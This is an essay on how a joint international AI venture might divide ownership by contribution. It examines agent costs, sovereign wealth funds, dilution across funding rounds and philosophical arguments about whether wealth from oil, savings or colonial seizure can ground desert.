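The agents are expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. At the median rate, the ten borrowed researchers would use $6 million of AI in a year, six times their combined public salaries. If the venture supplies the agents, the researchers' home state deserves no credit for what the agents do. If the state supplies them, the accounts should list the agents as computing, at cost.

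Whether automation raises or lowers a researcher's value depends on what else is scarce. A project might take forty hours of coding and ten hours of deciding what to test. If agents take over the coding, a researcher who used to finish one project a week could finish five, as long as there are enough chips for five. She becomes worth far more, while a colleague who could only write code is worth very little. If there are chips for only one project a week, the venture needs just ten hours of her time, and the gain goes to whoever supplies the chips.

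A rate fixed for five years would soon be too high or too low. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The venture should reset its rates at least once a year and leave earlier credits unchanged, as with chips.

Even then, a rule that credits hours can penalise the best work. A Korean researcher who found a way to automate half of the laboratory might do more for the venture than anyone else. But the venture would borrow fewer Korean researchers the following year, and South Korea would earn less equity because of her success.

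## Why the rule favours rich states and sovereign wealth funds

Even if the members of a joint AI venture agreed on a fair price for every chip, building and researcher, dividing ownership in proportion to contributions would give most of it to states that were already rich. These states can pay more at the start, borrow more cheaply and keep paying when the venture needs more money. They also have more hardware on their soil.

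### What 1% costs

Suppose the venture costs $500 billion. That is about half of what companies and governments will spend on data centres worldwide in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A 1% share would cost $5 billion. The table compares that sum with the rounded GDP and public spending of a rich, a middle-income and a poor country.

| Country | GDP | Yearly public spending | $5 billion as a part of GDP | Time it takes to spend $5 billion |
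|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 0.1% | 18 hours |
| Vietnam | $500 billion | $100 billion | 1% | 18 days |
| Rwanda | $15 billion | $5 billion | 33% | 1 year |

A poorer state could afford less than 1% of the project. If each country paid 0.1% of its GDP, Germany would pay $5 billion for a 1% share, Vietnam $500 million for 0.1%, and Rwanda $15 million for 0.003%. Germany would own more than 300 times as much as Rwanda, even though both had made the same effort relative to their income.

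A stake in a cheaper venture would cost less. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster of 2028 would cost $20.6 billion, which would put a 1% stake at about $200 million. That projection already looks low, since the Stargate campus in Abilene will cost well over $40 billion. But a lower price would not change the proportions, because Germany could still pay ten times as much as Vietnam by spending the same share of its GDP.

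Thresholds can make a small share worth even less. Forethought would give seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, which could exclude a founder. If the eight smaller founders divided their part of the bill according to GDP, New Zealand would supply about 0.3% of the founders' money and would have no seat.

Under the Forethought plan, India would get about 1% of the equity, based on its population, if it stayed outside the project and all outside countries were in good standing. But it would have no seat, because it would have invested nothing.

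### The same share at two interest rates

A state that borrows $5 billion to buy its share pays $150 million a year in interest at 3%, but $500 million at 10%.

Real differences in borrowing costs can be nearly as large. In October 2025 Kenya sold twelve-year dollar bonds at 8.8%, while the US government was paying about 4.1% on ten-year bonds. At those rates, interest on $5 billion would cost Kenya $440 million a year and the United States $205 million. Kenya raised only $1.5 billion in that sale, including some shorter bonds, so it would have had to borrow more than three times as much to raise $5 billion.

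The interest rate also determines how well the venture must do before a member makes a profit. Suppose two states each borrow $5 billion to buy equal shares and repay everything after ten years. At 3% the debt grows to $6.7 billion, and at 10% it grows to $13 billion. If the venture doubles in value and pays no dividends, each share is worth $10 billion. The state that borrowed at 3% gains $3.3 billion, and the one that borrowed at 10% loses $3 billion.

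Lenders charge some governments more because those governments are more likely to default. A defender of the key can rightly say that this is not the venture's fault, but the difference in borrowing costs makes equal shares a good investment for one state and a bad one for another, so a sensible finance minister in the second state will buy less.

Paying from savings also has a cost, because the state gives up what the money would have earned. Norway's sovereign wealth fund returned an average of 6.6% a year between 1998 and 2025, according to *Key figures* from NBIM, the part of the Norwegian central bank that runs the fund. At that rate, $5 billion would have earned $330 million a year, which is more than the interest at 3%. Norway's advantage is that it would owe nobody a fixed payment. If the venture failed, Norway and a state that had borrowed would each lose $5 billion, but the borrower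 would still have to pay its lenders.

### Computers that already exist

Countries that already have AI chips could contribute them without waiting for new ones. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They used data from the research group Epoch AI on large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025.

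Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) more recently estimated that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This does not show that either country has lost ground, because the newer estimate uses customs and production records instead of a list of known clusters and probably covers more of the world's chips. Abecassis and colleagues' figures for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to the power of about 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million.

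Under both estimates, a venture that accepts existing hardware faces the same problem. If the United States and the EU each contributed a tenth of the computing power on their territory, the United States would receive 94% of the joint credit and the EU 6%, based on the 2025 figures.

But most of this hardware belongs to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Washington can't count their chips as its contribution unless it pays for them. The American government therefore has much less to contribute than the 75% figure suggests, though it could buy computing time from these companies more easily than most governments.

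Other governments may also have less to contribute than a map of data centres implies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some of them still at the planning stage. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, those run by American companies accounted for 56% of the value. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. Still, a country with a large new data centre may be able to offer the venture only the land and the electricity.

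### Two members and three funding rounds

A venture that trains one model after another will keep needing money. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Spending rises more slowly because computing is getting cheaper, but each funding round will probably still be larger than the last.

Suppose that a rich state, R, and a poorer one, P, each pay $5 billion in the first round. The next two rounds raise $20 billion and $40 billion, and only R can afford to contribute.

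| Round | R pays | P pays | P's share under the contribution key | Venture's value before the round | P's share if new equity sells at market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% | – | 50% |
| 2 | $20 billion | $0 | 16.7% | $40 billion | 33.3% |
| 3 | $40 billion | $0 | 7.1% | $160 billion | 26.7% |

To keep its half under the contribution key, P would have had to pay another $10 billion in the second round and $20 billion in the third.

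Any member that stops paying loses part of its share, but the last column shows that it can lose far more under the contribution key than in an ordinary company. By the second round the venture has made progress and is worth $40 billion. A company would sell new shares at that value, so R's $20 billion would buy a third of a venture now worth $60 billion. Under the contribution key, R's $20 billion buys two-thirds, as if the venture were still worth only the $10 billion it had cost.

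After the third round the venture is worth $200 billion. P's 7.1% is worth about $14 billion, whereas its 26.7% would have been worth about $53 billion. The key has moved about $39 billion from the poorer member to the richer one, even though P helped pay for the first and riskiest round.

The contribution key would protect P if the venture did badly. If the venture had been worth only $5 billion before the second round, selling new equity at market value would have cut P's share to 10%, while the key would have left it at 16.7%. So the rule hurts members that cannot keep paying mainly when the venture succeeds, which is when their shares matter most.

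Dividends would widen the gap, because R would receive most of them and could invest them in the next round. P could also lose its seat on the board. A state that bought 1.1% in the first round and never paid again would hold less than 0.2% once the venture had raised seven times as much, too little to keep a seat under Forethought's rule.

### Why sovereign wealth funds do especially well

A state with a large sovereign wealth fund is in R's position, because it has savings it can use in every round. Universal Asset Owners' *The World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) collects the latest figures from the data firm Global SWF, which updated them in November 2026. The amounts per person are calculated from rounded populations, and the numbers of citizens in Abu Dhabi and Qatar are rough estimates.

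| State | Funds | Assets | Per citizen | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Government Pension Fund Global | $2,294 billion | $460,000 | $410,000 |
| Abu Dhabi | ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad | $1,813 billion | $3 million | $440,000 |
| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | $1,562 billion | $420,000 | $260,000 |
| Kuwait | Kuwait Investment Authority | $1,002 billion | $630,000 | $200,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | $906 billion | $45,000 | $26,000 |
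| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | $580 billion | $1.5 million | $190,000 |

Each of these states could buy a 1% share with less than 1% of its funds' assets. Together they have about 31 million citizens and more than half of the money in the world's sovereign wealth funds. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people and less than 1% of that money, according to IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026).

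Some of these figures are uncertain because ADIA, GIC and the Kuwaiti and Qatari funds keep their size secret, as Universal Asset Owners points out, so outsiders have to estimate it. IE University put GIC at $936 billion in April, while Global SWF put it at $1,161 billion in November. Investment returns are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Most of Norway's fund is easy to sell. In June 2026 it held about 98% of its portfolio in shares and bonds and 2% in unlisted property and infrastructure, according to NBIM's *The investments*. Its return in the first half of the year was 1,753 billion kroner, or roughly $180 billion, enough to buy a 1% share every five days. The fund can also lose money quickly. It lost 636 billion kroner in the first three months of the year before recovering.

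Other funds have less money ready to spend. Temasek and Mubadala own large stakes in airlines, banks and energy companies, which take longer to sell. Saudi Arabia's fund also has to pay for projects at home, and 11 of the 20 deals IE University recorded for it between July 2024 and December 2025 were Saudi projects or joint ventures. The Saudi fund has only $45,000 per citizen, so it is much less able than Qatar's fund to treat $5 billion as a small investment.

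Sovereign wealth funds can usually invest without a yearly budget vote. A finance minister who wants $5 billion for an AI venture has to persuade a parliament that could spend it on hospitals instead, while a fund manager can sell bonds. This advantage is greatest in the Gulf monarchies, where rulers closely control the funds. In Norway, the finance ministry sets the investment strategy, and the rules mostly limit the fund to listed companies, bonds, property and renewable energy. Norway's fund, the world's largest, might therefore need a public debate before it could buy a stake in a joint AI venture.

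Most funds can also wait a long time for their money. ADIA reports its returns over 20 and 30 years, so it could accept a decade without dividends. But their savings may not always be available. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI if the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz lasted.

A fund with ready money can also wait for good news before it pays. Suppose the members have spent $500 billion and the venture turns out to be worth $5 trillion. If the venture still accepted contributions under the contribution key, a fund could pay $100 billion and receive 100/600 of the equity, or 16.7%. That share would be worth $850 billion. The earlier members would lose $750 billion to a fund that had taken almost no risk. They would try to close the venture to new contributions before this happened, but they might not be able to if they needed more money for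 the next training run.

### What the funds have already bought

State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). Mubadala alone invested $12.9 billion and the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion.

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in investing state money in AI. MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala and the technology group G42 launched in 2024, committed $7 billion to the Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025. It also invested in OpenAI and Databricks that year. Mubadala backed Crusoe, which builds AI data centres.

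The Qatar Investment Authority and GIC joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025, and GIC co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026. Qatar also agreed to set up a $20 billion data-centre platform with the investment firm Brookfield. Saudi Arabia's fund launched an AI company, Humain, which announced a $10 billion joint venture with AMD. Norway has mostly bought shares on the stock market, and in 2025 it owned more than 1% of Nvidia.

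These sums are generally for the whole deal, not just the fund's part of it. Even so, sovereign wealth funds have become common investors in the most valuable private companies. IE University found that they had invested in 62% of the private companies worth more than $50 billion, but only 7% of those worth between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Few of these purchases show unusual foresight. Of 1,171 venture-capital deals that funds made between 2020 and 2025, about 16% were in companies that had already reached a value of $1 billion. Only 3% were in companies that later reached that value, and Temasek, GIC and Mubadala made more than 90% of those early investments. If what an investor deserves depends on early judgement, as Arnold argued about entrepreneurs, most funds have a weak claim. The contribution key would still reward them in full, because it depends only on how much they paid.

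### Is a fund's money the state's contribution?

The Forethought plan gives votes only to equity held by countries. A sovereign wealth fund is an investor owned by a country, so its equity could be treated as voting or non-voting.

At $5 billion for each percentage point, the 23% of equity that Forethought would sell to outsiders would cost $115 billion, or 5% of Norway's fund. If Norway bought it all, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined if the purchase counted as its contribution, and no votes if it counted as an ordinary investment, though its dividend would be the same either way.

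Evidence supports both views of what funds do. Javier Capapé, who edited the IE University report, says in DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds* that governments increasingly use the funds to carry out national strategies. In more than half of the 72 deals above $1 billion that his team recorded, the funds were lead sponsors rather than passive minority investors.

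But a fund may buy AI companies simply because they are profitable. IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by the funds' international forum, notes that GIC raised the Americas' share of its portfolio from 44% to 53% in two years. The forum leaves open whether GIC chose to move away from Asia or whether American stocks and AI companies attracted it.

The venture could settle the question by looking at what the government has agreed to do. If a government signs the treaty, accepts its limits on frontier training and orders its fund to pay, the money is a state contribution. If fund managers buy a stake to earn a return and are free to sell it, the government has taken on no obligations and should have no vote. Norway, for example, would not gain a vote merely because its central bank bought a stake as an investment.

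Each buyer would have to choose before paying whether to be an investor or a voting member. Otherwise a state could have its fund buy equity as an investor, then claim the votes once the stake was large enough to influence decisions. The venture would also need to count all the stakes that one government controls as a single holding. Otherwise Abu Dhabi could divide its purchases among ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and MGX to stay below a cap on any single member's votes. MGX would be the hardest to classify, because one of its two founders is a technology company.

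### What the large payers can say for themselves

Rich states can fairly answer that nobody forces them to pay, and that without their money there would be no project to own. If 150 countries each paid $100 million, they would raise $15 billion, or 3% of the cost of a $500 billion venture. Large payers would also bear most of the loss if the venture failed.

Poorer states might gain a lot from a venture they could never have started. Suppose access to its models raised Rwanda's GDP by 2%, which is $300 million a year. Even if the venture were worth $5 trillion, Rwanda's 0.003% share would be worth only $150 million in total. For a country that size, cheap and reliable access is probably worth far more than equity. A rule that gave Rwanda a larger share but deterred the main funders would leave it worse off.

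This is a strong argument for giving large payers enough to make them join, but a weaker one for giving them everything the contribution key does. Contributing is a real choice only for states that can afford it. The others may still have to live under the venture's rules, such as Forethought's limits on frontier training, even if they could never have afforded a seat on the board.

The size of the payers' contribution also doesn't justify giving a latecomer two-thirds of the venture for $20 billion when it is worth $40 billion without that money. Members could remove the latecomer's advantage without discouraging anyone from funding the first round.

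### Remedies that keep the key

The simplest remedy is to let members sell their right to contribute. In the second round of the example, P had the right to pay half of the $20 billion but lacked the money. Its $10 billion would have bought equity worth $20 billion, so the right was worth $10 billion. P loses the same amount through dilution, because its stake falls from $20 billion to $10 billion. If P could sell the right to a sovereign wealth fund, it would lose influence but no wealth. Listed companies often let existing shareholders sell such rights when they offer them new shares at a discount.

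Countries could also bid together. African countries have a combined GDP of roughly $2.8 trillion, so a 1% share would cost them about 0.18% of GDP, less than twice the burden on Germany. A regional development bank with rich shareholders could borrow the money at a lower rate than most of its members could alone.

A joint bid would make it easier to reach the threshold for a board seat. Intelsat's 1971 agreement let small investors combine their shares to elect a governor. It also let a group of at least five members from the same region elect one, however little they had invested. But a group still has to decide how its representative will vote. If African countries divided their joint share by contribution, South Africa, Egypt, Algeria and Nigeria would hold much of it, and Rwanda would hold only a small part of a share that was already small.

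Reserved shares would give poorer states more time to buy in. The venture might set aside 5% of its equity for them and let them buy it at the original price for ten years. If the venture failed, they would have lost nothing. If its value rose to $5 trillion, a state could borrow $5 billion to buy a 1% stake worth $50 billion, then sell a little over a tenth of it to repay the loan. A rich fund could get the same bargain by paying late under an open contribution key, but the treaty would offer reserved shares only to states that could not have paid earlier.

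The early members would have to pay for this discount. If poorer states bought the whole 5% after such a rise, they would pay $25 billion for equity worth $250 billion. The large payers might accept this in exchange for wider support, but they would have taken the risk for someone else's benefit.

Concessional loans, which have below-market interest rates, would let poorer states pay at the start. Suppose rich members lend a poor state $5 billion for thirty years at 1%, when it would otherwise borrow at 10%. Its interest falls from $500 million a year to $50 million. But if the state can't repay the $5 billion, the cheap loan has only postponed the problem. The lenders could agree to be repaid only from the venture's dividends, but they would then bear the loss if it failed.

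Such a loan also makes it unclear who has contributed. Discounted at the state's normal borrowing rate of 10%, its future repayments are worth about $760 million today, so the other $4.24 billion is in effect a gift from the lenders. If the venture counted only what each state had given up, the borrower would get about 0.15% of the equity and the lenders 0.85%. The members could still register the whole 1% in the borrower's name, but most of it would be a gift rather than something the borrower had earned by paying.

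## Whether payment from unequal wealth can ground desert

Suppose two states each pay $50 billion into a joint AI venture. The oil state pumps two million barrels a day at a cost of $15 a barrel and sells them for $80 each, so it can raise the money in a little over a year. The saving state has no natural resources. It set aside $1 billion a year for 31 years, earned 3% a year on its savings, and has now spent them all on the venture. The contribution key gives the two states equal shares.

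Many people would feel that something is wrong with this result. A state's ability to pay depends on its geography, history and inherited institutions, none of which it earned. The objection is that if a state does not deserve its money, it does not deserve the share that the money buys. This seems clearly true of the oil state, but it may also be true of the saving state, which could save only because it had a billion dollars a year to spare.

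### Foundations that nobody earned

The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar argument about individuals in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that nobody deserves to be born with more talent than other people or into a richer family. He also held that "even the willingness to make an effort" depends on a fortunate upbringing (quoted in David Schmidtz, *How to Deserve*, 2008).

Rawls thought that if a society's rules are just, people who do what the rules reward are entitled to the reward. But he thought that those who write the rules should not try to match rewards to a standard of merit that exists before the rules.

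To link a state's money to its share, the argument needs the principle that a party deserves what it gains by using something only if it also deserves the thing it used. Nozick (1974) rejected this principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, writing that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". A painter can deserve praise for a portrait without having done anything to deserve her eyesight, as long as she did not steal it.

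Nozick's second reply does not rely on desert. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) gives the example of Smith, who does not deserve to be stronger than Jones but is entitled to his strength because it violates none of Jones's rights. A government could defend its oil money in the same way, but this would show only that it was entitled to the share it bought, not that it deserved it.

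Alan Zaitchik explained in "On Deserving to Deserve" (1977) why the linking principle implies that nobody deserves anything. If a runner deserves a medal because she trained hard, the principle requires that she also deserve her capacity to train, because of some further fact about her, and that she deserve that too. The chain can never end, but every human life has a beginning, so nobody could deserve a medal, a punishment, an apology or anything else. Schmidtz remarks that on such a view the possibility of deserving anything "ended with the big bang". Zaitchik was more confident that some people deserve some things than that the principle is true, so he rejected the principle.

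Norway's chain would lead back to plankton that died in the Jurassic period, and the saving state's would lead through its schools and courts to their founders. The principle would take away both states' claims, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

But a narrower principle avoids the regress. In "Effort, Ability, and Personal Desert" (1979), George Sher pointed out that rivals often have the same undeserved assets. Two runners both have lungs they did nothing to deserve, and this doesn't make their race unfair, but an undeserved difference between them could. On the narrower principle, an advantage that one party doesn't deserve to have over another can't make it deserve more than the other. We can therefore stop looking for earlier foundations once we reach something the two had in common.

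Nozick and Zaitchik therefore show that a state can deserve something for a payment it was lucky to be able to make. But the contribution key must also justify giving some states more than others. If the oil state pays $50 billion and a poorer state pays $1 billion, the key gives the oil state 50 times the poorer state's share. Rawls's objection still applies to that ratio if it comes from the oil.

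Schmidtz would resist even this, because he regards luck as morally neutral. He thinks it can neither make people deserving nor prevent them from becoming so. He also argues that people can come to deserve an opportunity through what they later do with it. An oil state that spent its windfall on careful AI research might become more worthy of its luck than one that spent it on palaces. But both would get the same share under the contribution key if they paid the same amount.

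### Oil in the ground

Natural resources are easier to challenge than talents as a basis for desert. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the political theorist Charles Beitz argued that a talent is part of the person who has it and develops only if she works at it. Oil is there whether or not anyone works, and the people who live above it have no comparable connection to it. Beitz imagined representatives who had to agree on international rules without knowing how many resources their own countries had. He thought they would give every person in the world an equal initial claim to natural resources, and would allow departures from equality only if these helped the worst off.

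If the oil state has five million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, its equal share of the $50 billion would be about $30 million, and the other $49.97 billion would be everyone else's contribution. The calculation is extreme, because it gives the oil state no credit for finding the oil or saving the proceeds, and Beitz's principle allows exceptions. But it shows how little of the payment the oil state could claim as its own contribution just because the oil was in its territory.

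Many people share the intuition that talent is different from luck. *The Talent Paradox* (NHH, 2026) describes a large survey by researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) and elsewhere. Americans were more willing to accept inequality that came from talent than from luck, even after the researchers accounted for how much control respondents thought people had over each.

Oil wealth also depends on demand from other countries, and people seem to object less to that kind of luck than to pure chance. Yusof and Sartor ran experiments in which workers earned different amounts because chance matched them with buyers who needed particular skills. Americans accepted this "market luck" more readily than pure chance, though the workers controlled neither, and results from France and China pointed the same way. People might therefore see wealth from a jump in the oil price as more legitimate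 than a lottery win. That would make an oil state's share easier to defend in public, even though the state would not have caused the jump.

Norway deserves credit for saving most of its oil money when its politicians could have spent it as it arrived. More than half of the value of its sovereign wealth fund has come from investment returns instead of deposits. But the fund largely follows world markets, so any country with the same deposits could have earned similar returns, and a country without oil could not have made the deposits.

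The philosopher Leif Wenar focuses more on who owns the oil than on luck. In *Blood Oil* (2016), he accepts that a country's resources belong to its people, a principle found in two human rights treaties of 1966. He attacks the custom that lets anyone who controls an oilfield by force sell its oil. In his view, a government that sells the people's oil is selling stolen goods unless the people can find out about the sales, discuss them freely, and stop them without risking prison.

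Norway would pass Wenar's test, while a dictatorship that paid the same sum from the same amount of oil would fail it. Beitz's argument would count against both payments, because Norwegians did no more than the dictator's subjects to put oil under their territory. A venture can therefore use Wenar's test to check whether a government has the right to spend the money, but not whether anyone deserves to have it.

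### Money taken from others

Nozick's defence covers only assets that their holders acquired legitimately, and his principle of rectification requires past injustices to be put right. His defence would therefore not support the claim of a state that paid with stolen wealth.

From 1830 the Dutch government made villagers in Java grow coffee, sugar and other export crops for it. In the 1850s the profits supplied roughly a third of the government's revenue, and it used them to pay off debt and build railways. When Indonesia became independent in 1949, it had to take over about 4.5 billion guilders of colonial debt. The nine founders in the Forethought plan include the Netherlands but not Indonesia.

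Most Dutch income today comes from work done since the country lost Indonesia, and the economy grew faster in the decades after that loss than it had before. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a third of any Dutch payment today is tainted. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron also argued in 1992 that claims based on old wrongs can weaken with time. Nobody knows what the victims would have done with what they lost, and later generations on both sides have built their lives around the way things turned out.

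Even if the venture could trace the seized money exactly, refusing to credit it would not fully correct the shares. Suppose two states would each have paid $50 billion, but an old seizure moved $10 billion from one to the other, so the victim pays $40 billion and the other state pays $60 billion. If the venture doesn't count the seized $10 billion, the shares are 44% and 56%, and the victim still owns less than the half it would have owned without the seizure. The shares are equal only if the venture credits the $10 billion to the victim.

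### Wealth built by policy

The best case for the saving state comes from Rawls. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on how hard and how well its people work together, and much less on its natural resources. Japan became rich with few resources, while Argentina has often struggled despite having many.

Rawls imagined two countries with the same wealth and the same population. One decides to industrialise and save, and the other prefers a slower, more rural life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich as the second. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to benefit the second, since each had made its own choice.

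This is hard to reconcile with what Rawls had written about individuals. If a person's willingness to work depends on a fortunate upbringing, a country's willingness to save presumably depends on a fortunate history. Rawls could answer that he was writing about responsibility, and that a people can be responsible for its decisions without deserving the character that led to them. But his two countries start out equal, so the example gives a good reason to let differences stand when they come from choices, but not when one country had a head start.

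Few real countries resemble Rawls's example. Saving $1 billion a year takes 1% of national income in a $100 billion economy, but about 7% in Rwanda. Singapore has governed itself carefully, but it also sits on one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. South Korea became rich through education and exports, helped by American aid and access to the American market. The philosopher Thomas Pogge objects that Rawls's account leaves out international rules, such as those that let a dictator borrow in his country's name and leave later governments with the debt.

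Still, the saving state has a better claim than the oil state. If states can deserve things at all, the saving state is a single agent that gave up other spending 31 times for a distant benefit. Of its $50 billion, $31 billion came from deposits and $19 billion from returns on them. It deserves credit only for saving more than other countries would have saved with the same opportunities, and we cannot tell from its payment how much more that was.

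### Dividing money that two people have made

Economists have tested how people treat effort and luck when they divide real money. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 96 Norwegian business students each received 300 kroner, or about $50. Each student was then randomly assigned a high rate of return, which quadrupled an investment, or a low one, which doubled it. Students could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games, and up to 300 in total, and they kept whatever they did not invest.

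In each game, the researchers paired students and told them what each had invested, their rates of return and how much each had produced. Each student then proposed a way to divide the total. At the end, the researchers picked one proposal at random from one of the two games and paid it out, so every proposal could cost its author real money.

Suppose one player invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. Three views of fairness would divide the 1,000 kroner differently:

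| View | What counts | Division | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Neither investment nor luck | 500 and 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Investment only | 667 and 333 | 38.1% |
| Libertarian | Investment and luck | 800 and 200 | 18.4% |

The percentages are rough, with standard errors of seven to nine points. The students did not state their views directly. Their average offer was 27% of the total, and 75 of the 96 offered their partner less than any of the three views required. Cappelen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to separate what the students thought was fair from how much money they would give up for it.

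If q₁ and q₂ are the two investments, the liberal egalitarian rule gives the first player this part of the total:

q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)

The liberal egalitarian rule is the same as the contribution key, but the 38% of students who followed it would not necessarily support the key for states. The students all started with the same 300 kroner, so differences in investment reflected their own decisions, while states start with very different amounts. The rule is based on the idea that people should answer for their choices and not for their luck. A student who took that idea seriously would want to compare what each state paid with what it could have paid, and might well reject the key.

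Libertarians would not object that the payments came from unequal wealth. When states supply only cash, giving each state what its own money produced means using the contribution key, as under Clark's theory. Strict egalitarians would reject the key however the states had come by their money. So when some payers are richer than others, the key's natural supporters are the libertarians, the smallest of the three groups. This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because all the students started with the same amount of money.

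### Luck and merit in sixty countries

Norwegian business students are an unusual sample, but *Fairness Across the World* (2020) describes a much larger study, which Almås, Cappelen and colleagues ran through the Gallup World Poll in 2018. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided how to pay a real pair of online workers. One worker was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted for local prices. The participant could keep this split, move $1.50 to the second worker, or pay each worker $3.

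The researchers told some participants that a lottery had chosen the worker who got the money, and others that this worker had been more productive. They told a third group that a lottery had chosen the worker, but that half of any money participants moved would be lost. They measured the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 when one worker gets everything.

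The final results appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports that participants left inequality at an average Gini of 0.366 when luck caused it and 0.678 when performance did. The cost of moving money affected their choices much less. Worldwide, the researchers classed 37% of people as meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, 37% as libertarians, who accept both, and 27% as egalitarians, who accept neither.

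Each participant saw only one situation, so these figures describe populations rather than individuals. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) defines the egalitarian share as the proportion who split the money equally even when one worker had performed better, and the libertarian share as the proportion who left the inequality in place when it came from a lottery. The meritocratic share is the remainder.

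Views varied widely by country. Meritocrats made up 70% of the population in Canada and 68% in Australia, while libertarians made up 71% in China and 64% in Vietnam. Norwegians were the least willing to let a lucky worker keep everything. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance.

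The desert argument for the contribution key will therefore meet different objections in different places. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that he considers meritocracy a Western idea rather than a global one. A Canadian meritocrat might accept that contributors deserve more but ask whether their money came from oil or from good government, which wouldn't matter to someone who sees nothing wrong with gains from luck.

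Meritocrats also disagree about what causes inequality. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that people around the world tend to think luck causes more inequality than merit does. The team's earlier review found signs that people's beliefs about these causes are self-serving. In a negotiation, rich states would probably attribute their wealth to good policy, while poor states would attribute it to luck and empire, so both could appeal to merit and still disagree about what share each state deserves.

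### From two workers to two states

Judgements about two workers may not apply to two states. Two workers who split $6 equally get $3 each, but if New Zealand and India split a venture equally, each New Zealander would get nearly 300 times as much as each Indian. An egalitarian would have to decide whether to treat countries or people equally, and the experiments do not help with that choice.

The workers had also done the task themselves, a few minutes or hours earlier, whereas a state's payment may combine one generation's savings with another's taxes and with coal that a third generation dug up. Participants knew for certain whether a lottery or performance had caused the inequality, while historians still argue about why some countries are rich.

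Most participants in the 60 countries had nothing to gain, but governments would be dividing the venture among themselves. The students in the 2007 experiment also had their own money at stake, and they gave away much less than they seemed to think fair. Governments would probably do the same, even if their citizens disliked gains from luck.

A moral view does not become correct because 37% of the world holds it. But the experiments do show that many people who believe in reward for contribution also care about where the contribution came from, so a defender of the key cannot assume their support.

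### Desert from a fair start

A middle view is that payment creates desert only among states that started from a fair position. This view is popular when people judge individuals. In *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), participants voted on how to redistribute money. The largest group wanted to compensate people for their social background and for bad luck they could not avoid, but not for low effort or for gambles they had chosen to take. A policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, *Value in equality* (2025), similarly reports that 38.7% of respondents wanted to redistribute opportunities at the start, more than wanted to equalise final outcomes or to leave everything alone.

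States plainly have not started from a fair position, so a venture would need to correct for that. It could count only the part of each payment that came from the state's own efforts. If e_i is that part, written as a fraction of the payment, the shares become:

s_i = (e_i × c_i) / Σ(e × c)

The states' shares depend on how much of its money each is judged to have earned, which accounting can't determine. Suppose the oil state and the saving state each pay $50 billion, and the members decide that the oil state earned 20% of its money and the saving state 70%. They are credited with $10 billion and $35 billion, so the saving state gets 78% of the venture and the oil state 22%. If the members had instead settled on 40% for the oil state and 60% for the saving state, the saving state would get 60% of the venture.

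The formula also shows that Rawls's objection changes the paying states' relative shares only if some of them earned a larger fraction of their wealth than others. If every state earned the same nonzero fraction, the fraction cancels out and the shares are the same as under the ordinary key. If nobody earned anything, as in Zaitchik's regress, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

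Discounting unearned wealth could change the shares more if the venture did not give the payers the ownership that corresponds to their unearned money. Under the first set of figures, the two states earned $45 billion of the $100 billion they paid. They could therefore own 10% and 35% of the venture, and the rest of the world could own the other 55%. Aristotle's proportional rule allows this division.

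A venture could discount contributions according to national income per person, which statisticians already measure, instead of estimating what each state earned. But if the oil state and the saving state are equally rich per person, both get the same discount and end up with equal shares again. The discount would also penalise a country for growing rich through good policy. A rich state could evade it by lending the money to a poorer one in return for most of the dividends.

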